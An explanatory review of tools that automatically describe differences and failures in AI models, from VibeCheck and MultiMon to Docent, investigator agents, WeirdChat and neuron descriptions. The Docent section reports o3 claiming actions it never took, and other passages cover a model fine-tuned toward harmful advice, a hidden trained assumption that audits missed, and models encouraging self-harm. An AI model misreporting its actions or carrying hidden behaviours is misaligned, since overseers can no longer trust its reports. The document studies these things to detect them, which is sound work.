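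The researchers suggest that the dates of the photographs could explain the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. ImageNet's creators collected all its images before 2012, whereas part of ImageNetV2 comes from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. The researchers also ran VisDiff separately on each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNetV2's dining tables more often came with people posing for a picture, and its hand-held computers more often showed apps such as Twitter and WhatsApp. For the class "horizontal bar", VisDiff reported more men's gymnastics events, and the researchers found photographs from the 2012 Olympics among them. ImageNet could not have included those pictures, so they are good evidence for the difference in dates.

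It is less clear that Instagram-style photographs caused the drop in accuracy. CLIP measures how closely an image matches its representation of the phrase, not where the photograph appeared. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether classifiers do worse on the Instagram-like images within each dataset.

Dunlap and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNet itself. They compared images that two ResNet classifiers got wrong with images they got right, and one of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find the images that contained people. In classes where about half the images contained people, ResNet-50 was right on 67.24% of images with people and 69.96% of those without. For ResNet-101, the figures were 68.75% and 72.30%. This is a useful independent check because the detector does not depend on CLIP. The effect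 is small, though. Even if every ImageNetV2 image contained a person and no ImageNet image did, it would explain at most about a third of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2.

VisDiff's dependence on CLIP is a greater problem when CLIP is also a model being studied. The researchers took the images that CLIP classified correctly and ResNet did not, and compared them with all other images. One of the top descriptions was "brands and specific product labeling", which agrees with earlier findings that CLIP is sensitive to text in images. But CLIP's strengths may also affect the ranking, since a concept it represents well is more likely to separate the two sets.

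### Comparing models that generate images

VisDiff can also compare the outputs of two generative models. The researchers compared Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2, using 1,634 prompts to propose differences and 10,000 others to test them. Version 2 produced more "vibrant and contrasting colors" and more images with frames or borders. On the test prompts, average colour saturation was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1, which confirms the first difference without using CLIP.

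A comparison of all the images can miss a difference that appears only for certain prompts. Dunlap's doctoral dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), describes CompCon, a system for finding such differences. It finds a visual attribute on which two image generators differ and drafts a description of the prompts that produce the difference. It then writes new prompts that fit the description, checks what share of them produce the difference, and revises the description to increase that share. CompCon found, for example, that the generator PixArt tends to include wet streets in images for prompts about desolation in cities. It also found age bias in PixArt's images of people in traditional professions.

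### How VibeCheck finds and scores an axis

VibeCheck defines a *vibe* as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way that people notice, such as from formal to friendly. For a prompt *p*, the score ν(*p*) is 1 if model A's answer is closer to the high end (here, "friendly") than model B's, −1 if model B's is closer, and 0 if the answers are about equal or the axis does not apply.

GPT-4o discovers axes by reading the two models' answers to five prompts at a time and listing how they differ. VibeCheck normally uses 20 prompts in each round and keeps the axes that come up most often. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then score other pairs of answers on these axes. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as 0 if it depends on the order. VibeCheck averages the two judges' verdicts and rounds halves away from zero, so the score is 1 if one judge chooses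 A and the other finds no difference, and 0 if they choose opposite models.

Dunlap and colleagues test the axes in three ways:

- *Do the judges agree?* VibeCheck computes Cohen's kappa for the two judges and discards axes below 0.2.
- *Does the axis tell the models apart?* The *separability score* is the average of ν(*p*) over all prompts. If A's answer is higher for 50 of 100 prompts, B's for 30 and neither for 20, the score is (50 − 30)/100 = 0.2. VibeCheck discards axes with scores close to zero, using a cut-off of 0.05.
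- *Does it predict which answer people prefer?* A logistic regression predicts the preferred answer from the scores on all the axes, and the researchers measure its accuracy on held-out prompts.

A second regression uses the same scores to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks for new axes in the pairs that this regression gets wrong, and the process runs for three rounds in most experiments.

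The cut-offs are low enough that an axis on which the models do not really differ could easily pass, since the standard error of the separability score is about 1/√400 = 0.05 with 400 prompts and no ties. The researchers do not use preference to select axes, because they assume that the axes matter to users if the prompt asks GPT-4o for informative ones. The accuracies on held-out prompts are therefore better evidence than an axis passing the cut-offs.

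### Llama 3 compared with GPT-4 and Claude

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, Llama-3-70b had ratings similar to those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both did better on traditional benchmarks such as MMLU. VibeCheck found differences that such benchmarks do not measure. Llama was friendlier and funnier, gave more examples, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The words "I", "we" and "you" were three times as common in its answers. People on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer answers with more humour and formatting and less comment on ethics, which may help explain Llama's high rating.

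For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a fixed list of ten common ways in which language models' answers differ. These are the accuracies in per cent, from the table in Dunlap's dissertation:

| | All prompts: model | All prompts: preference | STEM: model | STEM: preference | Writing: model | Writing: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.68 | 60.00 | 65.20 | 55.99 | 74.09 | 60.58 |
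| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.34 | 59.34 | 68.71 | 57.31 | 77.19 | 62.04 |
| Fixed list | 72.10 | 61.11 | 65.94 | 58.38 | 75.00 | 59.49 |

VibeCheck's axes were clearly better than the fixed list at identifying the models, but no better at predicting preferences, except on writing prompts. The paper's abstract reports 61% accuracy on preferences for VibeCheck's axes, but this table shows 61% for the fixed list. Further rounds also helped to identify the models, though accuracy on preferences across all prompts fell slightly.

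The preference results on other tasks are harder to interpret. On maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405b had solved, the axes identified the model with 97.09% accuracy and predicted the preferred answer with 72.79% accuracy. The axes also showed that Llama explained its steps in more detail than necessary, which a score for correct answers would not reveal. But GPT-4o's answer was preferred 76% of the time, so always choosing GPT-4o would have predicted preferences better, unless the researchers balanced the test set. The same holds for news summaries, where the axes predicted preferences with 61.42% accuracy although one model won 71.12% of the comparisons.

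### The judges and the meaning of a preference

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the preferences for the maths answers and the summaries, so GPT-4o helped to judge its own maths solutions against Llama's. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that judges can favour their own outputs. People supplied the preferences in the Chatbot Arena comparison, but Llama-3-70b was both one of the models compared and one of the two judges that scored the axes.

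The judges also make ordinary mistakes. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, they agreed least on the use of personal pronouns (kappa of 0.32), even though a simple program could count these words. There is little reason to rely on a judge for properties that software can measure directly.

A proposer can also miss its own weaknesses. An earlier study had listed ten differences between human and GPT-3.5 answers, based on comparisons by 200 people. VibeCheck found eight of them, some only approximately. It missed that GPT may fabricate facts and that GPT keeps strictly to the question while humans digress. The researchers attribute this to the GPT proposer, because both are weaknesses of GPT models.

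Even an axis that predicts preferences well need not explain them. People may prefer a model because its answers are correct, and correct answers may also seem more engaging. Dunlap's dissertation includes a method that addresses part of this problem, in a study of models that answer questions about images. It extends the usual formula for ranking models from pairwise votes so that the probability that a person prefers A's answer to B's is

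σ(β_A − β_B + γ · *z*),

where β is a model's strength, *z* measures differences in style such as length and the number of headings, and γ is the effect of style. Allowing for style changed the rankings considerably for image captions.

An experiment would be more convincing, as with the links in the spam messages. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* judges an explanation of a model's behaviour by how well it predicts what the model does after a change to the input. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. To test whether humour caused a preference, researchers could remove the jokes from an answer and ask people to compare the answers again.

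### Later tools for large sets of outputs

VibeCheck needs a separate set of language model calls for every pair of models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which Dunlap co-wrote with other researchers at Berkeley and MIT, reduces this cost. One "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the texts, and a sparse autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features are active in each. The system compares how often each feature occurs in two models' answers, and a language model summarises the largest differences. The method also works for models with private weights, because the reader processes only the text of their answers.

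This method identified larger differences than two baselines modelled on VisDiff and VibeCheck, which cost two to eight times as much. The researchers also compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than any of the others, by 20 percentage points, and invited further interaction more often, by 46 points.

StringSight, a later tool from Dunlap, works with text, images and the step-by-step records (*traces*) of AI agents. A language model lists the behaviours it finds in each response, such as "provides step-by-step reasoning". StringSight groups similar behaviours into clusters, then calculates how common each cluster is for each model and whether it correlates with scores such as accuracy. According to the documentation page *Output Files*, users can also request confidence intervals and describe their task to direct the search.

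These frequencies measure how often the language model recorded a behaviour, which may differ from how often the behaviour occurred. Many responses may have a trait that the model doesn't record because it seems unremarkable. StringSight also has a mode in which a judge checks every response against a fixed list of behaviours, which would reduce this problem. The project's overview gives no figures on how accurate the extracted behaviours are.

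Other groups have built similar tools. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that looks for patterns of failure across many agent traces. Hodoscope, introduced in the post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, summarises each action of an agent and places similar actions close together on a map, so that people can see where one model's actions are concentrated and another's are not. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for words in context that one language model generates more easily than another, such as "were" in "if you were".

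### An outside evaluation

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the two main approaches in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The lead authors are at the University of Freiburg, though Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the one on sparse autoencoders. In one method, which resembles VibeCheck, a language model lists the differences between two answers, software clusters them, and a language model summarises each cluster. The other adapts the sparse autoencoder method. The team applied both methods to answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a judge tested the resulting descriptions on 500 held-out prompts.

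Kempf and colleagues measure *frequency* (*f*), the share of prompts for which the described behaviour occurs, and *accuracy* (*a*), the share of those for which the description names the right model. Counting each correct case as 1, each wrong case as −1 and all others as 0 gives an average of

*f*(2*a* − 1).

VibeCheck's separability score is an average over prompts, so it combines how often a behaviour occurs with how reliably it identifies the right model. A behaviour that occurs for 5% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.05. A behaviour that occurs for every prompt but identifies the right model only 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance, gets the same score, even though the first may be a rare but serious fault.

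In the first experiment, the researchers compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. With both methods, they found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. This description had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the method without the autoencoder showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

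Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer version. Both methods found more tables in the preview's answers. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The VibeCheck-style method described the tables as ones that "present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method named the characters used to draw them. Across the experiments, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, so the larger differences reported in the autoencoder paper may depend on how well the competing method is built.

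In the third experiment, the researchers used a version of the model Gemma trained to assume that the user is female, and neither method found this assumption. Both methods reported side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers. Better prompts might have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods are not ready to serve as safety audits by themselves, and suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed the assumption.

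With access to the weights, researchers can also train a model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights that makes all the copies describe their own behaviour. The extra weights also worked on models that others had fine-tuned in very different ways.

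## Finding systematic failures automatically

VibeCheck and its successors describe how two models' outputs differ, whether or not either model is wrong. Other work from Steinhardt's group looks for errors and tries to describe them. A *systematic failure* is a describable class of inputs on which a model often errs. "The model drew eight chairs when the prompt asked for four" describes a single error, which might disappear with a slightly different prompt. "The model ignores numbers" also covers prompts that nobody has tried yet, so a researcher can test it by writing new prompts with numbers and counting the errors.

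### Human biases as hypotheses

The group's first study of this kind, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022), examined models that write computer code and took its hypotheses from psychology. Jones and Steinhardt followed the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who uncovered biases in human judgement by asking carefully constructed questions, without knowing how the mind produces the answers.

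One such bias is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people first asked whether the figure was above or below 10%, and 45% among those first asked about 65%.

Jones and Steinhardt suspected that a code model would stay too close to a wrong solution in its prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and did the following for each problem:

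1. They took the opening lines of a correct solution and added lines that make it wrong, such as a loop that prints every input.
2. They put this wrong function in front of the original problem and asked the model for a solution.
3. They ran the tests to see whether accuracy fell.
4. They checked whether the model's program contained the added lines.

The last step is needed because a strange prompt could lower accuracy for many reasons. Accuracy fell for both models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex wrote the misleading loop in 32–61% of its programs. Copying does not fully explain this. In a variant where the added lines joined the inputs as text, Codex repeated the final added line in 26–46% of programs but copied the whole wrong function in only 7–12%.

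A test modelled on the *framing effect*, in which irrelevant wording changes people's choices, had an even larger effect. Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated function before the problem, with a single line such as "raise NotImplementedError" as its body. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, Codex repeated the line in 81% of its programs, compared with 4.5% without the extra function. Part of this may be reasonable prediction, since a file with one unfinished function may well contain another, but it is still a failure for someone who wants a working program.

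Later work suggests that human biases are a useful source of hypotheses. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 language models and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. But a list of human biases is unlikely to suggest errors that people don't make.

### Sentences that CLIP barely distinguishes

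MultiMon, a system Tong and colleagues built in 2023, finds its hypotheses in data. It looks for pairs of inputs that should give different outputs but give the same one, which means at least one output is wrong. The researchers call this *erroneous agreement*, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

They applied it to CLIP's text encoder because many image generators use that encoder to process their prompts. If two prompts have almost the same vector, such a generator has little information with which to draw different pictures. Comparing vectors is also much cheaper than generating pictures or videos, which took over a minute each with some of the models. MultiMon works in three steps:

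1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. A second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, serves as a reference. Among the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.7 according to the reference, MultiMon keeps the 150 that CLIP considers most similar.
2. A language model reads these pairs and lists general types of failure, such as ignoring quantifiers.
3. GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each type. The *success rate* is the share of new pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

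With GPT-4 in the second step, MultiMon found 14 systematic failures. They included ignoring negation, numbers and spatial relations, and confusing who does what in a scene. Twelve had success rates of at least 50%, and seven of those reached at least 75%. Researchers had already found some of these weaknesses with purpose-built benchmarks.

GPT-4 might have drawn these weaknesses from its training data instead of from the pairs. To check, the researchers prompted language models to list failures without showing them any pairs. The responses included only two of the 14 failures, and the average success rate was 29.3%, so the pairs from the first step were essential.

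The results also depended on the language model and the sentence collection. Claude found 11 failures and GPT-3.5 found eight. Only the MS-COCO image captions revealed that CLIP confuses past, present and future events, and only SNLI revealed the problem with numbers. If the reference encoder also misses the difference between two sentences, MultiMon cannot find the failure, because its first step discards the pair.

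Users can direct the search to a particular subject by restricting the pairs in the first step. For self-driving cars, MultiMon found five failures, four of which had success rates above 95%. Users can also ask for new examples about a subject in the third step. Doing so produced the pair "Autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "Autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign".

### Errors in the generators built on CLIP

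A high CLIP similarity suggests that an image generator will make a mistake but doesn't guarantee it. Tong and colleagues therefore generated images for 100 of MultiMon's pairs with Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. For comparison, they did the same with 100 pairs from a version of MultiMon that started from random captions. Two of the researchers judged which sentence each image matched, if either, without knowing which system had produced each pair.

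At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the comparison pairs. The share of wrong pictures must be lower than 80%, because a pair counted as a failure even if only one of its two pictures was wrong. The comparison still shows that MultiMon finds specific weaknesses, and that its high failure rate isn't merely the result of generators failing on most prompts.

The researchers used the same judgements to choose the threshold of 0.88, where about 65% of pairs led to a wrong picture. So a pair that counts as a success in MultiMon's third step can still produce two correct pictures.

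Other kinds of generators made similar mistakes. Shap-E, which produces 3D scenes, put eight chairs in a scene that should have had four. VideoFusion showed a spinning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Some of the failures also appeared in systems that do not use CLIP to encode text. The researchers took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper and tried them on DeepFloyd, which uses T5's text encoder, and DALL-E 3, whose encoder is private. About 70% of the prompts produced errors in each system. The paper had already used these prompts as clear examples of failure, so the rate for new prompts may be lower.

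Running MultiMon on T5 itself revealed eight failures, with an average success rate of 77.3%. According to the paper, two of them, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, are unique to T5. However, the paper also lists differences in time among CLIP's failures.

Tong and colleagues warn that reusing one component in many products spreads its errors to all of them. Repairing CLIP alone would not solve the problem, because developers would also have to retrain most of the generators to work with the new vectors.

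### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Tong and co-authors, including one from Berkeley, looks for erroneous agreement in CLIP's image encoder, using DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, as the reference. A pair of images is *CLIP-blind* if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

The researchers inspected such pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25% on average. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the vision-language models scored below 25%. GPT-4V did better but still scored more than 50 points below people.

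GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. The researchers then tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger models and more training data helped with colour and the state of an object, but not with the other seven patterns. The average score was 19.3% for the smallest original CLIP model and 39.3% for the best of the ten.

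LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models that use CLIP to process images, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations cover only nine patterns, however, and some patterns may be harder for any model. An experiment gives better evidence that CLIP is responsible. When the researchers replaced part of LLaVA's CLIP input with DINOv2 activations, the model answered more questions about these patterns correctly, though it became worse at following instructions.

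Newer models do much better on the same questions but still make many mistakes. Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, tested 11 models, the newest of which date from 2025. These are the shares of pairs that some of them answered correctly, in per cent:

| Model | All nine patterns | Orientation | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 84.18 | 80.00 | 66.67 | 81.25 |
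| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.41 | 73.33 | 91.67 | 56.25 |
| GPT-4o | 70.95 | 66.67 | 50.00 | 56.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.42 | 73.33 | 58.33 | 56.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.32 | 66.67 | 58.33 | 62.50 |
| Grok 4 | 39.67 | 33.33 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| *Mean of all 11* | *64.18* | *56.67* | *56.06* | *52.27* |

A single pair changes the scores for orientation, counting and position by 6 to 8 points, so small differences between models mean little. The questions have also been public since January 2024, so some models may have been trained on them. Basappa and colleagues also turned the questions into prompts for three image generators, which did worst on counting and on writing text in images.

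More recent tests use other images and tasks, so they can't show whether current models still fail on CLIP-blind pairs. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), accuracy rose from 54.69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one group of tasks, and from 29.76% to 57.14% on another. On the 85 visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting separate regions in a picture, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, compared with 96.1% for people. Strong models can still fail on visual tasks that people find easy, though not necessarily because of CLIP's old weaknesses.

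### Searching the transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and its mistakes can be hard to find in the record. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. In *Introducing Docent* (2025), Meng, Huang and colleagues, including Steinhardt and Schwettmann, presented a tool for summarising, clustering and searching such transcripts. They intended it to reveal unexpected behaviour, broken tasks and faults in the software around the model. Broken tasks and software faults can make an agent look less capable than it is.

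A typical search resembles MultiMon's second step, except that the user first says what to look for. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of an agent trying to open files that don't exist. A language model checks each transcript for this behaviour and describes what the agent tried to open and why. A later step groups the descriptions by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a newer version that accepts broader questions, such as why one version of a model scores lower than another, and produces a report that cites the transcripts behind each claim.

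The citations let a user check whether the reported failures are real. To estimate how many failures the language model missed, the user would also have to read a random sample of the other transcripts.

Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation into how OpenAI's o3 claims to have taken actions it never took. In a funding appeal, Transluce reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it was part of the safety analysis before the release of Claude 4. These claims are about Docent's adoption, not its accuracy. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers a similar tool, Inspect Scout. One of its ready-made scanners looks for cases where a model refused a task rather than being unable to do it.

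### Searching for inputs that produce a behaviour

MultiMon produces a description from errors, while an *investigator agent* starts with a description of a behaviour and searches for prompts that make a model behave that way. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues at Stanford, MIT, Transluce and Berkeley trained such agents in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). One target behaviour was explaining that veins look blue because of deoxygenated blood, a common misconception. The researchers used another language model to check whether each response matched the description.

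Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting the response to a given prompt only requires running the model. Li and colleagues therefore collected the target model's responses to a large set of prompts, then trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. They trained it further to favour prompts that produced the desired response more reliably, and also rewarded prompts that read like ordinary language and differed from those it had already found. A trained investigator can handle new descriptions without a separate search for each.

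In most experiments, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The investigators reached a hallucination rate of 85%, which measures how well they find prompts that lead to false statements, not how often the model makes them in ordinary conversations.

Rare behaviours are harder to search for because most attempts give no sign of progress. The *3b1b Talent* summary of Transluce's work, published by 3Blue1Brown, describes later agents that guide their search using a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. These agents produced realistic prompts for larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, and found harmful behaviour that nobody had reported before.

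*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), released in July 2026, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of Qwen3.6, with over 175,000 transcripts. The behaviours range from fairly harmless, such as inventing a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian, to dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. Each pattern is a group of similar prompts that lead to the behaviour. The researchers sampled many responses to estimate how often the behaviour appears, and found it in 1% of responses for some patterns and consistently for others.

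Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged these responses using a list of yes-or-no questions. Automated searches tend to exploit gaps in such a list. Under an early version, for example, advice to apply ice to the skin counted as encouraging self-harm. People therefore labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels. This corrects false alarms better than omissions, because people saw only transcripts the search had found. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six models under study, so it judged its own responses as well as the others'.

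Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why the models behave in these ways. They suggest that other researchers could use the catalogue to find which parts of a prompt trigger a behaviour, or to trace the behaviour to the training data.

### What the searches miss, and how often failures occur in use

Each of these systems needs a person or a model to name the failure. The cognitive-bias tests need a known bias, and MultiMon needs a language model that recognises the pattern in the pairs. For WeirdChat, the researchers chose broad categories in advance, such as harm to users and misinformation, and considered only behaviour that a single prompt can produce, so the catalogue would not include a model that behaves badly only late in a long conversation. Finding few failures may therefore mean that the model is reliable or that the search was narrow.

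A large number is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how long the search ran and how finely the researchers divided the results. If pattern *k* covers a share *qₖ* of the prompts that people actually send, and the model fails on a share *rₖ* of those prompts, then patterns that do not overlap contribute a total failure rate of

*q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + … + *qₙrₙ*.

WeirdChat estimates *r* for the prompts it found, but not *q*. Suppose one pattern covers one prompt in 100,000 and leads to the behaviour 1% of the time, while another covers one prompt in 1,000 and always leads to it. The first produces one failure in ten million responses and the second produces one in a thousand, yet each counts as one pattern.

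Anthropic's tool Bloom also generates its test scenarios automatically, but it reports the share of test conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of a given behaviour. Anthropic compares 16 models on this rate, which is more useful for comparison than a count but still depends on the generated scenarios.

In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described the aim of measuring how close AI systems are to failure in real-world use. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, and a very large one if failures are rare. If 3,000 random conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level.

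With so many conversations, a language model would have to do most of the judging, and even a low error rate can produce far more false cases than real ones. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 real cases and about 10,000 false ones.

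## Describing the neurons of a language model, and scoring the descriptions

WeirdChat catalogues how models misbehave but doesn't identify which parts of the models are responsible. One way to look for those parts is to describe every neuron in words, so that researchers can search the neurons by subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, too many to describe by hand. In October 2024, Transluce published descriptions of all of them, written and scored by language models.

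The pipeline is based directly on a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. It also resembles the proposer and validator that Zhong and colleagues used on collections of text.

### OpenAI's method and its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They did the following for each neuron:

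1. GPT-4 read exemplars, together with the neuron's activation at every token, and wrote a short description.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some excerpts of text, and predicted the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is called *simulation*.
3. Software compared the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the real activations *aᵢ* and the predicted ones *pᵢ*, over all tokens of all the excerpts:

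*r* = Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √(Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²),

where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score.

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, found a "don't stop" neuron during the project and noticed that the descriptions tended to be too broad. A made-up example shows how the score treats this error. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description is simply "the word 'stop'":

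| | Don't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4. The top of the fraction is 8 + 48 + 8 + 8 − 12 = 60 and the bottom is √(80 × 120) ≈ 98, so the score is 0.61. But suppose this sentence is one of 20 excerpts of the same length, and each of the others contains a single "stop", right after "don't". The score rises to 0.97, although the description is just as wrong as before.

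According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than descriptions written by people. The method also did worse on larger models.

### Transluce's pipeline for Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues, including Steinhardt and Schwettmann, improved how descriptions are written and how the simulation is done. They took excerpts from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and split them into three equal parts. They used the first for exemplars and the second to choose between descriptions, and held out the third for a final test.

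A neuron's activation in Llama is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues describe the positive and negative activations separately. One neuron has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

The model that writes the descriptions, the *explainer*, reads 10 to 20 exemplars in which markers highlight the most active tokens. OpenAI had listed a number after every token, which breaks up the text and led to lower scores. The explainer writes many descriptions of the same neuron, each time from a different selection of exemplars. The quality varies greatly, as these five descriptions of one neuron show (some are shortened here):

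| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The pipeline keeps the description with the highest score. The average best score rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off. It follows a power law closely enough that Choi and colleagues could predict the results for 26 to 50 attempts from those for 25 or fewer. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the descriptions less varied.

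Scoring so many descriptions with a large model would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator, which predicts a neuron's activations from a description. Training a good simulator required accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to choose those, so they trained it in two stages. They trained the first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best descriptions of other neurons, and trained the second version on those. Each score is based on the 20 excerpts on which the neuron is most active and five random ones, which penalise broad descriptions.

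They improved the explainer in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned the explainer on the best of these. The fine-tuned explainer then wrote 25 descriptions for each end of every neuron in Llama, and they put the best of each 25 in the database. Writing and scoring the descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

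Finally, they trained an explainer with 8 billion parameters on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which scored higher than the original GPT-4o-mini. The original would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the fine-tuned version achieved with 50. A small open model can therefore write descriptions that score as well as those of the proprietary model it learned from. The published database does not include the small model's descriptions.

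### Comparison with a human expert

Four people wrote descriptions of a few neurons, and the one with the highest scores, who was one of the researchers, went on to describe 100 random neurons. He or she could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it. The final scores come from the excerpts that nobody had used to choose between descriptions:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons for which the automatic one scored higher |
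|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The larger simulator gives a fairer comparison because it wasn't trained on automatic descriptions. Those descriptions still score higher with it, but by a smaller margin. The explainer also had more attempts, 25 per neuron against an average of three for the human. The result shows that the pipeline competes well with a careful person at getting a high score, but not that people would find its descriptions clearer or more accurate. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn to give high scores to wording that means little to a person.

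The scores are also hard to compare with OpenAI's, which averaged 0.151. Transluce studied a different model on different texts, and used 20 strongly activating excerpts for every five random ones, whereas OpenAI used five of each.

### Monitor and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Transluce released the descriptions together with Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons matter for a chosen part of a conversation. A language model groups these neurons by their descriptions, and the user can then strengthen or suppress a whole group and see whether the answer changes.

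In Transluce's best-known example, several language models wrongly claimed that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. For this question, Monitor showed groups of neurons connected with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so Transluce suggested that these associations made 9.11 seem larger. When these neurons were suppressed, Llama answered correctly.

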